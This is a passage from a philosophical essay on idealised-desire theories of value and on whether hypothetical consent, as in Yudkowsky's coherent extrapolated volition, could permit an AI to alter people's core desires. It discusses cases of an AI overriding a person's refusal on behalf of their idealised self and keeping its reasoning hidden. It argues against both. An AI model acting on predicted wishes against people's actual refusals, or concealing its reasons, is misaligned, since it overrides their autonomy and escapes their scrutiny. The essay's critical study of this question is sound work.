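The idea is appealing, since people often want things only because they misunderstand them. In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), Richard Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive repeated and vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Suppose a man has feared dogs since one bit him at age four. If he would lose this fear after dwelling on how rarely dogs bite, the fear is irrational in Brandt's sense.

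A fully informed person's wants can be a poor guide for someone who knows less. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013) give the example of a woman who wants to see a film. She ought to look up when it starts, but a fully informed version of her would not want to, because she would already know.

Peter Railton avoids this problem in *Moral Realism* (1986) by asking the informed person for advice. His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Railton imagines Lonnie-Plus, who has complete and vivid knowledge of Lonnie and his situation and makes no mistakes about how to achieve his ends. What Lonnie-Plus wants to drink himself doesn't matter. Railton asks what he would want to want if he had to take Lonnie's place, and the answer is clear liquids. In general:

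X is good for a person if their fully informed self would want them, in their actual circumstances, to want X.

Yudkowsky applies a similar idea to morality when he defines what is right by a person's extrapolated decision-making. He compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. Counting is a function that takes a physical scene and returns a number, and the result doesn't depend on what anyone believes. Rightness also comes from a function, but a vastly more complicated one, and a person's present values determine which function it is. So if a pill made someone want to kill, killing would still be wrong.

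If an AI rewrote Marta's desires, that wouldn't make it right for her to neglect her father either. But the theory allows new arguments to change the verdict, provided they don't "hack" the listener's brain. Yudkowsky relies on standards that people would themselves endorse to separate sound arguments from hacks.

### Defining value or finding it

An improved self's wishes could matter because they *make* something good for a person, or because they are good *evidence* of what is good for that person. A doctor's opinion that Lonnie should drink water is evidence. It doesn't make water good for him, and he could reasonably weigh it against other evidence.

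The difference affects how much a counterexample matters. A single absurd result counts heavily against a definition of value, which has to give a clear and plausible answer in every case, whereas a source of evidence can sometimes be wrong and still be worth consulting. Railton's theory falls somewhere between the two. He defines what is good for Lonnie by reference to Lonnie-Plus, but adds that the facts about Lonnie's body, tastes and circumstances make clear liquids good for him and explain why Lonnie-Plus would recommend them.

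Yudkowsky uses extrapolation as a definition in his moral theory and as evidence in CEV, his practical proposal. An objection to the definition therefore might not refute the proposal.

### Sobel's four objections

In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), the philosopher David Sobel criticised theories that identify a person's well-being with what they would want if fully informed, calling the approach unworkable. Muehlhauser and Williamson pick out four of his objections, which apply as much to extrapolating a single person as to Railton's advisor.

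Sobel's first objection is that there are *too many voices*. People's outlooks change over time, so their idealised outlooks presumably would too. Marta's idealised self at thirty might advise her to stay near her father, while her idealised self at sixty might say she should have moved away. Picking one of these advisors looks arbitrary, and averaging their opinions requires some way of weighting them. Expecting all the advisors to agree would also require an argument.

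Sobel's next two objections concern how the advisor could learn enough to compare different lives. He thinks that some experiences can only be judged by having them, and that having one can make it impossible to have another in the same way. Someone who has kissed many people cannot find out what kissing someone new would be like for a person who has never kissed anyone. The obvious solution is amnesia, where the advisor lives one possible life, forgets it, lives the next, and recovers all the memories at the end.

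Sobel objects that remembering a life is very different from living it. Suppose the advisor has lived as a nun and as a professional gambler. When both sets of memories return, the convent may seem dull in a way it never did to the nun, and the advisor's judgement of it will be unreliable. He also objects that suddenly regaining the memories of so many lives might drive the advisor insane. Requiring the advisor to stay sane might not help, because anyone who could survive the process might be too unlike the original person to set a standard for them.

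The last objection is that the advisor might conclude that the actual person would be *better off dead*. Someone who suffers severe brain damage may find their new life unbearable because they compare it with the old one, although a person who had always lived that way might be content. An advisor used to enormous knowledge and ability could misjudge ordinary human life in the same way. A similar bias could affect advice about core desires. An advisor who had lived thousands of lives might see the years Marta spends looking after one old man as trivial, and recommend that she stop caring about him.

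### Whether the advisor has any authority

Connie Rosati argues that even if a perfectly informed advisor could exist, the actual person might have no reason to listen. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, Rosati requires that a person's good connect with something the person cares about. Imagine a woman who freely points out her friends' failings. To understand fully how this hurts them, her advisor must be able to empathise with them. If the woman herself lacks that ability, she may care about the advisor's wishes no more than someone who hates chocolate cares what a chocolate-obsessed version of herself would order. She could reasonably protest that the advisor is "not really her".

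This describes the contented sociopath almost exactly. His advisor understands what his victims feel because the idealisation has given the advisor sympathy, which the sociopath neither has nor wants.

According to Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, Rosati accepts that an advisor need not be the same person in the ordinary sense, as long as the advisor addresses the concerns that made someone seek a wider view. But she worries that fully informing a person could introduce traits that the person would find repugnant.

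She also argues that the advisor may be impossible. To compare a life of sympathetic attention to others with a life of determined insensitivity, the advisor would have to appreciate each from the inside. That would take a personality so changeable that no self would remain to prefer either life. Norlin replies that she shows only that such an advisor is hard to imagine. He suggests that a more modest theory, which gives people only the information they can take in, might escape both arguments.

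Rosati also objects that full-information theories identify people with their current motives, and so cannot properly address someone who is asking what kind of person to be. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among those motives. This is a good reply for Anthony, who already wishes he cared about others, but it doesn't answer the objection for the contented sociopath, who has no such ideal.

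Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, raises the difficulty using the example of David, who is miserable in a foreign city and doesn't know about a music festival near his apartment. If David already loves music, the advice to go depends on a taste he has now. But if he feels nothing for music, the fact that he would love it if he were fully informed seems to give him no reason to go.

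That conclusion seems too strong. People who have never tasted pineapple can have a good reason to try some, because they might like it. But this is a reason to offer them some and let them judge it by their own tastes, not to change those tastes first.

Shemmer asks what standards the idealised self should use when advising the actual person. John might want his neighbour to sweep their shared path more often, but this would serve John, and his wanting it is little evidence of what is good for the neighbour. Similarly, an idealised self whose goals differ from the actual person's might give advice that serves its own goals. Requiring the idealised self to be benevolent would make the definition circular, because benevolence means promoting a person's well-being, which the theory is trying to define. Shemmer therefore requires that the idealised self be able to justify its advice to the actual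 person, or at least to somebody that person could reasonably trust.

Some advice is easy to justify to the actual person. If a man is about to drink petrol because he thinks it is gin, his advisor can point out that he wants to stay alive. But suppose the advisor has converted to a religion, which the facts permit but do not require, and now wants the actual man to convert too. The advisor can say that the new faith seems wonderful to someone who holds it, but can't connect it with anything the man already cares about. Shemmer thinks it would be unreasonable for the man to follow this advice.

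Shemmer sees the strictness of this requirement as a problem for full-information theories, because it also rules out harmless advice, such as suggesting vanilla ice cream to someone who has only had chocolate. But strictness seems to be a merit when the advice would change someone's core desires. The requirement permits advice that helps people get what they want, and it prevents an advisor from imposing a new desire on them just because the advisor has come to like it.

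### The parliament of selves and Yudkowsky's replies

Muehlhauser and Williamson answer Sobel by treating extrapolation as evidence of what a person values, not as a definition of what is good for them. They call the extrapolation of one individual *personal CEV*. An AI only has to be able to learn the person's values from it with reasonable accuracy, so that the AI's designers end up with what Yudkowsky calls a "Nice Place to Live".

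They suggest doing this with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. The AI would simulate many versions of one person, starting from different moments in the person's life and developing along different paths. Some of these versions would form a parliament and reach a single decision by voting and trading with one another. No member would need to live several lives and forget them, so the objections about amnesia and madness would no longer apply in their original form.

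They admit that the "better off dead" objection still has force. No member of the parliament has had every relevant experience, so members may misjudge lives they have not led. If most possible lives would drive a person mad, choosing members at random could produce what the paper calls "a vote by the mad". There is also the familiar worry that accurate simulations might themselves be people.

Selecting the members is a more serious problem than the paper suggests. If 60 of 100 simulated Martas vote to care less about her father, the AI might have found that majority only because it sampled many paths on which she moved abroad at twenty. A different sample could have reversed the vote. Someone has to decide which paths represent Marta, and that decision will partly determine which of her desires survive.

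Yudkowsky replied to the objections by saying that he needs a procedure a computer could at least approximate. An AI designer learns little from the instruction to do what is good, just as a chess programmer learns nothing from the instruction to play "good moves". He had expected conflicting voices from the start, which is why he measured spread in his 2004 essay. He considered the parliament the best available way to combine those voices.

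He traced the "better off dead" problem to how people judge losses. They typically feel a loss two to two and a half times as strongly as an equal gain, so an advisor who took its own far better state as normal would see ordinary life as a terrible loss. But judging outcomes from a shifting baseline leads people into circular preferences in laboratory experiments, and an AI would have to remove that inconsistency before it could work out a coherent set of values. The resulting advisor would judge outcomes directly and would also know how the actual person experiences them.

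His answer about comparing lives is more relevant to core desires. He observed that he would think heroin a wonderful idea if he became addicted to it, but he didn't want an AI to count that as a reason to give him the drug. The procedure should use his *current* values to judge possible future experiences, including the experience of having new desires satisfied. He conceded that he did not know how a procedure could value conscious experiences without itself being conscious.

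Judging by a person's current values would protect Marta, who would reject the life of videos. It would equally protect the contented sociopath, who sees no point in sympathy. Yudkowsky could avoid this by letting the improved self judge, but then he would need to explain why sympathy counts as an improvement and heroin doesn't.

### Why idealise at all?

David Enoch asked in *Why Idealize?* (2005) what justifies idealising people's desires. It makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because the time doesn't depend on the watch, and a charged watch is more likely to show it correctly. But if the watch's reading determined the time, a slow watch would be right by definition, and nobody would have this reason to replace its battery. If people's desires likewise make things good for them, it is unclear why anyone should correct those desires first.

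Enoch's opponents can't use actual desires instead, because then drinking the petrol would be good for the man who wants what is in the glass. Enoch thinks it is not enough for them to reply that idealised desires give more sensible results, since many theories could match the results people already believe in, and a good theory needs some further reason in its favour. He makes an exception for philosophers who openly propose to revise the ordinary concept of value, as several defenders of idealised desires do.

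*Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) defends the kind of theory Sobel had criticised fifteen years earlier. A company that wants to know which ice cream people like best might clean their palates between tastes and vary the order of the flavours, so that each person finds out what each flavour is like. This requires no independent fact about which flavour is best. Information improves desires in the same way, by showing people what their options are like. A woman who longs to marry her high-school sweetheart, without knowing that they would make each other miserable, wants the marriage as she imagines it. If she still wants it once she has an accurate picture of it, she wants the marriage as it would actually be.

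Sobel's defence, which Enoch answered in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*, is persuasive for facts. But Sobel acknowledges that idealisation loses this justification if it cannot give people an accurate picture of their options, and his earlier argument about first kisses suggests that sometimes it can't. In CEV, his defence supports the clause *knew more*, but gives much less support to *were more the people we wished we were* or *had grown up farther together*. Neither reducing Fred's hatred nor removing trash television from the company he keeps gives him a more accurate picture of Steve's death. Dale Dorsey complains that both critics and defenders have overlooked how different the roles of idealisation can be. Each clause of CEV therefore seems to need its own justification.

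Enoch's question is also awkward for Muehlhauser and Williamson, because they have to say what idealised attitudes are evidence of. If there are truths about value that don't depend on anyone's attitudes, improving the judge makes obvious sense, but then any wise judge would do, and the sociopath's own idealised self deserves no special deference. If his idealised attitudes make things valuable for him, the problems with the definition return. An AI could instead aim for a world that nearly everyone would find pleasant to live in. This is a sensible practical goal, but it doesn't show that anyone's core desires are mistaken.

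### Carlsmith and the galaxy-sized advisor

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described an ideal advisor theory as roughly his best guess about the nature of value, but he argues that it can't provide the authority people hope for. He first points out that a fully informed advisor would be very strange. No human brain could hold all the relevant facts, so he imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy.

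Carlsmith imagines galaxy Joe, an idealised version of himself, showing him an ideal world where intricate patterns of light bounce between microscopic mirror-like machines. The machines compute something humans have no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks it probably isn't conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe gravely tells him this would be a ridiculous mistake. Carlsmith knows he would agree if he went through the process that created galaxy Joe, but he can't tell from this whether galaxy Joe has seen something precious or has gone wrong.

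A novel can raise the same doubt. Suppose an altruist learns that a certain book, which contains no false statements or errors of logic, turns most of its readers into egoists and would do the same to her. She could call this brainwashing before reading the book, but afterwards she would say that it had shown her a more compelling way to live. It is unclear whether her idealised self should have read it. The earlier test of whether a method would produce any conclusion its user liked doesn't settle the matter either, because the book's effect depends on its content.

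Someone must therefore decide which procedures reveal a person's values and which replace them. Carlsmith considers three ways to decide: by a standard that doesn't depend on the person's attitudes, by her actual attitudes, or by the attitudes she would have if idealised.

Full information is the natural candidate for a standard that doesn't depend on the actual person's attitudes, because a fully informed person has nothing more to learn from the world. But we would hesitate to let a vastly more intelligent descendant of a dog decide whether to put the dog down, and Carlsmith asks why humans should be different. The order in which people learn things may also matter. Someone whose partner loves the Stoics may read Seneca, move to another state, make new friends, and end up with values she would not have acquired if she had met somebody else first. Facts alone also cannot resolve a conflict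 between two things she wants for their own sake. Requiring the idealised self to be empathetic, calm or consistent as well would narrow the results, but each requirement is itself a value judgement. Carlsmith questions the choice of calm, for example, by asking "Why a cool hour, instead of a hot one?"

**The person's actual attitudes.** CEV partly relies on a person's actual attitudes when it appeals to the people we wish we were. But a person may be torn about who she wishes to be. The approach also gives some of her desires authority over others without explaining why. Carlsmith's Harriet wants a colleague to suffer and wishes that she didn't. Most people are glad when the wish takes priority, but it doesn't do so automatically, any more than Mary's wish not to want cake does. A person's attitudes to methods of reflection could also be mistaken. If she discovered that her favourite method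 would make her give up something she cherished, she might reasonably reject the method. And some people would choose a method that shut out new information early and left them permanently deceived.

Using her idealised attitudes to choose the procedure would correct such mistakes, but it is circular, because she needs a procedure to find out which one her idealised self would choose. She could look for a procedure that approves of itself, but those are far too easy to find. Someone who brainwashed her into wanting only paperclips could also make her regard the brainwashing as enlightenment. She could have each step checked by another process, such as ten copies of herself who think about it for a thousand years. But a hundred copies and a billion years would seem better still, and their steps would need checking too.

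Carlsmith still thinks idealisation can be useful. Different procedures may converge, and even if they don't, they may agree about a good deal. For example, hardly any plausible idealised version of him would devote his life to eating bricks, so doing that would be a mistake for him. He suggests treating idealised selves as advisors whom a person may trust to different degrees. He would trust a version of himself who could travel anywhere and see the effects of his actions, but would trust that version less as it became harder to understand. A friend of his was distressed that his own idealised self might resemble Voldemort. Carlsmith answers that the friend could refuse to follow that self.

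### When good idealisations disagree

Suppose an AI extrapolates Marta many times, varying only the order in which each version reads books and meets people. Every version ends up knowing the same facts and having reasoned equally carefully. Half of them think that caring for her father is among the best things in her life. The other half conclude that her devotion grew out of guilt, and no longer want to care for him for its own sake.

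Railton anticipated something like this in a footnote. He wrote that an advisor might find several sets of wants equally appealing, which would make the person's good "just pluralistic". He hoped that the order in which beliefs changed would not matter in the end, but admitted that this was a big "if". Pluralism is harmless when it means that Marta could live equally well as a nurse or as a carpenter. But the case for replacing her core desire was that a better-informed Marta would see it as a mistake. That case fails if another, equally well-informed Marta would keep the desire, because the AI would then have no error to correct.

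A parliament could still produce a majority, but the result would depend on which Martas the AI had sampled. Alternatively, the actual Marta could look over her idealised selves and decide which of them to trust. She would be less informed than any of them, but they have already been corrected for her ignorance, and the remaining choice is about who to be. This works only if Marta makes the choice herself, because an AI that predicted her choice and acted on the prediction would be extrapolating again.

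CEV's convergence condition leads to a similar answer, since the AI would have to wait for Marta to choose. In the meantime, the AI could act on any wishes that all the idealised Martas share. If all of them would be horrified to learn that her father's medicine was making him worse, the AI should tell her about the medicine.

Agreement among the idealised selves would be better evidence, but it could also mislead. Carlsmith raises the possibility of an idea so potent that it captures every mind on the way to full information, whatever precautions the mind takes. The idealised Martas might then all agree only because they were all vulnerable to that idea. Even without such an idea, agreement has limited force for someone like the contented sociopath. If every well-informed version of him cared about his victims, he would learn how being well informed would change him, but not that he was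 failing at anything he was trying to do. His victims have a much stronger complaint, and it justifies restraining him whatever his idealised self would say.

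## Whether hypothetical consent can authorise changing people

Even if agreement among idealised selves doesn't prove that a core desire is a mistake, it might still count as permission to remove the desire. Surgeons do things to people that would be assault without consent. A defender of CEV could say that the AI has everybody's consent too, because everybody would give it under better conditions. This would be *hypothetical consent*, the agreement a person would give under specified conditions but has not given. The argument runs:

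1. Under better conditions, everyone would agree to the change.
2. Whatever people would agree to under those conditions, they have authorised.
3. So an AI may make the change.

There are reasons to doubt that everyone would agree, even if they knew more and had thought for longer. But suppose they would all agree that people should stop wanting to outrank one another, because the desire makes so many of them miserable. Ines, a swimmer, has wanted to be the best since she was nine. She knows the usual complaints about competition, likes being competitive, and tells the AI to leave her alone, but her idealised self would agree to lose the desire. The argument succeeds only if that agreement counts as her permission.

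### A contract nobody signed

The best-known objection comes from the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin's *The Original Position* (1973), a critique of John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls imagined people choosing principles of justice while temporarily ignorant of their own talents, tastes and convictions, so that nobody could bargain for principles that favoured them. He thought actual institutions should follow the principles these people would choose. Dworkin objected that a hypothetical contract is "no contract at all", rather than a weaker sort of contract.

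Dworkin gives the example of two poker players who discover mid-hand that the deck is a card short. One wants to throw the hand in. The other holds the winning cards and refuses, although he would certainly have agreed to the rule before the game. According to Dworkin, the fact that he would have agreed shows only that throwing the hand in is fair and sensible. If the second player could show that it was unfair, the first could not appeal to an agreement they never made.

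In another example, a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday but learns on Tuesday that it is valuable. A court clearly shouldn't make him sell it for $100 on Wednesday. A defender of CEV might reply that the man knew less on Monday, whereas the idealised Ines knows more than the actual one. But the extra knowledge doesn't help much. When a dealer offers $100 for a painting that is a worthless copy, the owner would gladly sell if he knew the truth. The dealer may tell him it is a copy, but may not take the painting and leave the money.

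Rawls never claimed that his imaginary contract was binding. In a passage that Dworkin quotes, Rawls says that readers already accept the conditions he places on the choice, or could come to accept them through philosophical reflection. The contract then sets out reasons. Stark (2000), in *Hypothetical Consent and Justification*, lists several philosophers who likewise hold that hypothetical consent helps to justify principles, even though it doesn't bind anyone. She adds that most moral duties don't depend on consent. For example, the rule against hurting people applies even to those who never agreed to it.

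This is a good reply on behalf of Rawls, but it doesn't give the AI permission to change Ines. She objects to having her mind altered, which normally needs consent, not to a general moral principle. And if the idealised agreement only sets out reasons, someone has to tell her what they are. The AI could explain what her idealised self noticed about competition, and Ines could answer, just as the poker player could.

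### When refusing would be wrong

Some obligations arise without anyone's agreement, and the philosopher David Estlund has tried to show that a duty to obey can be one of them. In *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, Estlund (2005) begins by noting that people usually treat agreement given under duress as void, but give a refusal its full effect however bad the motives behind it. He asks why a refusal couldn't sometimes be void as well.

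Estlund imagines a flight attendant organising help for the injured after a crash, who tells a passenger called Joe to do as she says. Joe wrongly refuses. It would be strange if he could escape a duty to obey her just by being despicable, so Estlund concludes that the refusal is void and that Joe is under her authority as if he had agreed. Estlund calls this *normative consent*. It applies even if nobody asked Joe, because refusing would have had no effect. The attendant also keeps her authority when she makes small mistakes. If she sends Joe for bandages when it would be wiser to look for water, he should still fetch the bandages.

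Under this theory, CEV wouldn't justify an AI in acting without asking. Normative consent exists where refusing would be *wrong*, while CEV estimates what people *would agree to*. Idealised people might agree to give up rivalry because life would be more pleasant without it, but Ines does nothing wrong by preferring a less pleasant life with races in it. The contented sociopath is a better candidate for normative consent, since he may well be wrong to refuse to become less dangerous.

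Still, Estlund doesn't think every wrongful refusal is void. If someone never lets a roommate play the stereo, the refusals eventually lose their force. But if a friend has often lent you his car and you meanly refuse to lend him yours, he still may not take it. A refusal of sex likewise forbids it, whatever the reasons. Estlund admits he has no settled criterion, but he observes that ignoring the refusal in the car and sex cases would let another person interfere with someone's property or body, whereas voiding Joe's refusal only gives Joe a duty. On this view, the sociopath might have a duty to follow instructions meant to reform him, but nobody would gain permission to interfere with his mind.

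*On Estlund's democratic authority* draws a related distinction between a state's authority (its power to create duties by giving commands) and the permissibility of what it does. A good reason to act does not establish either, as with the neighbour who broke in to repair the wiring. The AI could be right that Ines would be better off without her ambition and still lack permission to remove it.

Edmundson (2011) doubts that normative consent can explain even a citizen's duty to obey, arguing that it has too few of the virtues of real consent. If he is right, normative consent gives CEV even less support.

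### The unconscious patient

Hypothetical consent does seem to matter in medicine. Suppose a woman arrives at a hospital unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent for this, but here they may go ahead, and the natural explanation is that she would have agreed. Dworkin accepts a similar case, arguing that the patient loses nothing by not being consulted because his will was already inclined towards the transfusion. Dworkin thinks this holds even if the patient later converts to a religion that forbids transfusions and then condemns the doctor.

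Enoch (2017) gives the most careful defence of such cases in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*. He first considers an argument that the woman's hypothetical consent doesn't help justify the transfusion even in this case. She would agree because she wants to live and has people and projects she cares about, and those reasons seem to justify the transfusion directly.

Enoch answers with a comparison from chemistry. Several different physical structures can make a substance soluble in water. If what matters is whether it dissolves, "it is soluble" can be a better explanation than a description of its particular structure, because the other structures would also have made it dissolve. Similarly, the patient might agree out of love of life, fear of death or blind trust in doctors. If the doctor may treat her whatever her reason, then her agreement matters in its own right.

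This answer works well when the condition is "if she were conscious" or "if he knew the facts". Enoch thinks it may fail for "if he were rational", because asking what a rational person would accept may already be asking what there is good reason to do. CEV's clause *knew more* is closer to the first two conditions. *Had grown up farther together* is harder to defend because it describes a person with a different history and perhaps a different character, whose agreement is weaker evidence of what this patient wants.

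Enoch then compares two unconscious patients who would both refuse a transfusion if they were awake. One is terrified of needles, and the other is a Christian Scientist whose religion, as Enoch describes it, forbids the treatment. He thinks the doctor may treat the anxious patient, but finds it at least more troubling to treat the Christian Scientist. The anxious patient may see his fear as a nuisance and want to be rid of it, whereas the Christian Scientist's faith is part of how she understands herself, so overriding it attacks something close to the core of who she is.

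The example counts against CEV because Enoch stipulates that both patients would drop their objections if they were rational. Their idealised selves therefore both agree to the transfusion, but he still thinks the two cases differ. The difference depends on which attitudes each patient now identifies with. Ines identifies with her ambition, so it is more like the Christian Scientist's faith than a fear of needles. The same reasoning favours changing Anthony, who already wishes he cared about others.

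People can also fail to live up to their commitments. Enoch imagines a devout Christian Scientist who, if he were conscious and close to death, would lose his nerve and ask for a blood transfusion. Enoch isn't sure what a doctor should do if the man is unconscious, but suspects that both the commitment and the predicted request have some weight. An AI would often face such conflicts, since it could predict people's moments of weakness as well as their principles.

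### When the person is awake and says no

Enoch distinguishes two reasons why consent matters to autonomy. One is *nonalienation*, a person's ability to live by her own deep commitments. The other is *sovereignty*, having the final say over certain matters. His example of sovereignty is a dinner at which his daughter, worried about his health, won't pass him the salt. None of his deep commitments involves salt, but if he insists, the decision is his, because it is his body and his dinner.

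Hypothetical consent can sometimes protect nonalienation, because treating people as they would wish to be treated respects what they care about. But it can't satisfy sovereignty. If the father has decided to have salt, it doesn't matter that he would have decided differently after reading more about blood pressure. The doctor can reasonably rely on what the unconscious woman would have wanted because she cannot decide anything for the moment, whereas Ines can decide and has said no.

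People do sometimes override an actual refusal. In a familiar example, a man is about to step onto a bridge that he doesn't know is unsafe, and a bystander who doesn't speak his language holds him back while he protests. Enoch treats this as another case where it is natural to appeal to hypothetical consent. The example is probably the closest precedent for an AI that acts against people's wishes on the basis of what they would want.

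But the bystander protects something the man already wants, which is to reach the other side alive, and holding the man's arm doesn't change his desires. The bystander uses force only because he can't explain, and he should tell the man about the bridge once an interpreter arrives. The AI and Ines share a language and there is no emergency, so if her idealised self has learned something important about ambition, the AI could tell her.

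Changing someone's values also removes the usual check on hypothetical consent. When the patient wakes up, she can judge the doctor's guess by the values she had when he made it, and complain if he was wrong. Ines could not do this after losing her ambition, and her approval would count for as little as the altered Marta's.

The idealised Ines may also agree to lose her ambition only because a thousand years of growing up in gentler company have already removed it. She would then be giving up something she no longer has, on behalf of the real Ines, who values it greatly. Her agreement would mean more if she still longed to win but, knowing all the facts, decided she would rather stop. An AI could look for such agreement by adding knowledge to its model of her and leaving her ambition in place. But if new facts alone would persuade her, there is even more reason to give the real Ines those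 facts and ask her.

A defender of CEV could still question how much weight her refusal deserves. *False Consciousness for Liberals, Part I* (Enoch, 2020) begins from the observation that consent is both extremely important and often suspicious, then discusses adaptive preferences. The same suspicion can apply to a refusal. Ines may have become so competitive because her father treated second place as a disgrace. That would be a good reason to offer her time away from him and see whether she still feels the same, but it wouldn't mean she had consented.

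### Reasons that people can inspect

Yudkowsky doesn't rest his case on hypothetical consent, and he denies that CEV has moral authority over anybody who disagrees with it. Between humans, he holds that if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", and nobody should believe a politician who claims to follow Fred's volition while Fred protests. He relaxes this rule for an AI because he bases it on two human failings, being bad at predicting what others would want and being too fond of meddling in their lives.

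An AI might well lack those failings. But they explain only why people shouldn't trust one another's predictions, and a person's sovereignty doesn't depend on how well others can predict. If the daughter at the dinner table were a brilliant cardiologist, she would be more likely to be correct about the salt, but that wouldn't give her any more right to withhold it.

Yudkowsky also wants the AI to keep quiet about its reasoning, so that people go on doing their own philosophy. He adds that anyone who argued with their own extrapolated volition would be inventing excuses for rejecting a conclusion they would otherwise have reached. He would rather CEV "shut up and help". Silence is sensible for a machine that deflects asteroids, but for one that changes people's core desires, it undermines the reply that Rawls's defenders gave to Dworkin. That reply depends on an imaginary agreement showing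 people the reasons behind it, and here they wouldn't be allowed to see those reasons.

Rawls's *publicity condition* requires people to choose principles on the understanding that everyone will know them. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he sets out three levels of publicity: citizens know the principles that govern their institutions, they broadly share the general beliefs that support those principles, and the full justification is available to anyone who wants it. Rawls points out that institutions shape people's characters and aims, and he thinks free citizens should be able to know about this influence and accept it.

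The small set of background rules that Yudkowsky imagines would go some way towards this, since he wants people to be able to learn and understand them all. But people still wouldn't know why the AI had chosen those rules. Rawls requires only that the justification be available, so a possible compromise is for the AI to keep a record of its reasons that anyone may read, and otherwise say nothing. Some people would still come to depend on the record, but others could use it to catch mistakes. The compromise fails for changes at long distance, where by definition the person can't understand the result however open the record is.

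Theories of *public justification* go further and make power depend on reasons that the people subject to it could accept. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), Gerald Gaus argues that a moral rule has authority over people only if each of them has sufficient reason, by their own standards, to endorse it. He idealises people modestly. A reason belongs to someone if they would recognise it after a respectable amount of good reasoning from what they already believe and value. If we idealised them much further, we would be blaming people for ignoring reasons they had no realistic way of finding. For a rule to have authority, Gaus also requires that the actual society has come to live by it.

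Jonathan Quong idealises people's moral commitments more than their reasoning. In *Liberalism without Perfection* (2011), he argues that laws must be justifiable to *reasonable* citizens, who accept that people are free and equal, that society should be a fair system of cooperation, and that thoughtful people will go on disagreeing about how to live. If an actual person rejects a law because he denies that others are his equals, his objection doesn't count against it. Gaus complained that this is sectarian, since it justifies liberalism only to people who already accept its main ideas. Quong holds that basic rights shouldn't depend on the agreement of people who reject freedom and equality.

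The dispute affects whose refusal an AI could set aside. On Gaus's account, Ines could block the change if she would still refuse after a few weeks of honest thought about why she swims, whatever she would think after a thousand years. Quong might disregard a refusal based on contempt for other people, but Ines can want to beat her rivals and still respect them as equals. Quong also argues that governments shouldn't act on judgements about which ways of life are worthwhile, and a programme to rid people of ambition would act on such a judgement. Gaus and Quong use idealised agreement mainly to restrict what those in power may do to people as they are, whereas CEV could use it to justify changing them.

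Enoch rejects even the more modest use. He calls it "entirely ludicrous" to coerce someone during a real political disagreement while assuring her that her liberty is intact because she would accept the policy under suitable conditions. He argues that a dictatorship whose policies matched everyone's deep commitments would still be a dictatorship if the people it governed had no say.

### Agreeing before the result is known

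CEV has a better defence, which relies on actual agreement made before anybody knows what the procedure will recommend. In Arbital's comparison with physics, two scientists, Millikan and Nannikan, are deciding what an AI should believe about the mass of the electron. Millikan thinks the mass is 9.1 × 10⁻²⁸ grams, and Nannikan thinks it is a million times smaller. Each would hate to see the AI programmed with the other's figure and would dislike a compromise. But they can agree that the AI should weigh the evidence by the rules of probability, prefer simpler explanations, and accept whatever follows.

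Arbital makes the same point about values. If Alice wants the AI to follow her extrapolated wishes and Bob wants it to follow his, Alice has no good argument to offer Carol unless Carol's wishes are closer to hers than to Bob's. Extrapolating everyone's wishes is the obvious compromise. Yudkowsky tests his proposal by imagining religious terrorists who are programming an AI but are cautious enough to fear their own mistakes. He asks what advice he would give them, then follows it himself. Anybody may suggest a policy, but he removes the adviser's name from it so that nobody can recommend that the AI give them control of the world.

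This is a real advantage over letting one group write its morality into the machine, and Dworkin would give such an agreement some weight. He says that if a group contracts in advance to settle its disputes in a certain way, the contract is itself an argument for doing so, even against a member who misjudged her own interests when she signed. But it has this force only for the people who made it. The engineers might all sign, but Ines hasn't, and saying that she would have signed appeals to hypothetical consent again, while actually asking everyone would be a different proposal.

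The scientists can also check the answer. Nannikan can accept a result he dislikes because he can examine the measurement and repeat it. Arbital remarks that agreement is easier if the AI doesn't tell anyone the answer, but in physics withholding the answer would defeat the purpose. The electron has a mass regardless of what either man cares about, but it is much less clear that there is a similar fact about whether Ines should want to win.

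What happens to the loser matters even more. If the experiment goes against Nannikan, he will probably change his mind, because he wanted to know the truth and the evidence convinces him. If he is stubborn, he will go on being wrong. Suppose the two men had added a clause under which the AI would rewire the loser's brain to make him believe the winning figure. The fairness of the experiment would not justify that clause, since rewiring Nannikan isn't part of finding out what an electron weighs.

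Even if people agreed to such a clause, their agreement might not be valid. Estlund notes that most of the major consent theorists held some rights to be inalienable, and many people think that nobody can become a slave by agreeing to it, however sincerely. A right not to have one's core desires replaced could also be inalienable, but that seems too strong, because it would prevent Anthony from asking for help. More plausibly, people can waive the right for themselves and withdraw the waiver at any time before the change is made.

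Suppose Ines did sign an agreement to abide by coherent extrapolated volition, and objects when she hears the result. The others could fairly hold her to much of it. She couldn't complain if the AI stopped building stadiums or gave its prizes to teams. But her signature wouldn't entitle the AI to change what she wants over her objection, just as a signed consent form doesn't entitle a surgeon to operate on a patient who has since refused.

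## Paternalism and the alteration of people's motives

A surgeon who operates on a patient after she has refused, because he is sure she will be better off, is acting paternalistically. The philosopher Gerald Dworkin (not the Ronald Dworkin of the poker game) defines the term in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. An act or omission is paternalistic if it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy without their consent, and the only reason for it is the belief that it will make them better off or promote their interests or values.

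The interference can consist of lying or withholding information. A doctor who hides a fatal diagnosis to keep a patient cheerful is acting paternalistically, even though he hasn't forced her to do anything. But locking up a violent man to protect his neighbours is not paternalism, because it isn't done for his sake. So an AI that changed the contented sociopath would be treating him paternalistically if it did so because caring about people would improve his own life, but not if it did so only to protect his victims.

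### Changing means and changing ends

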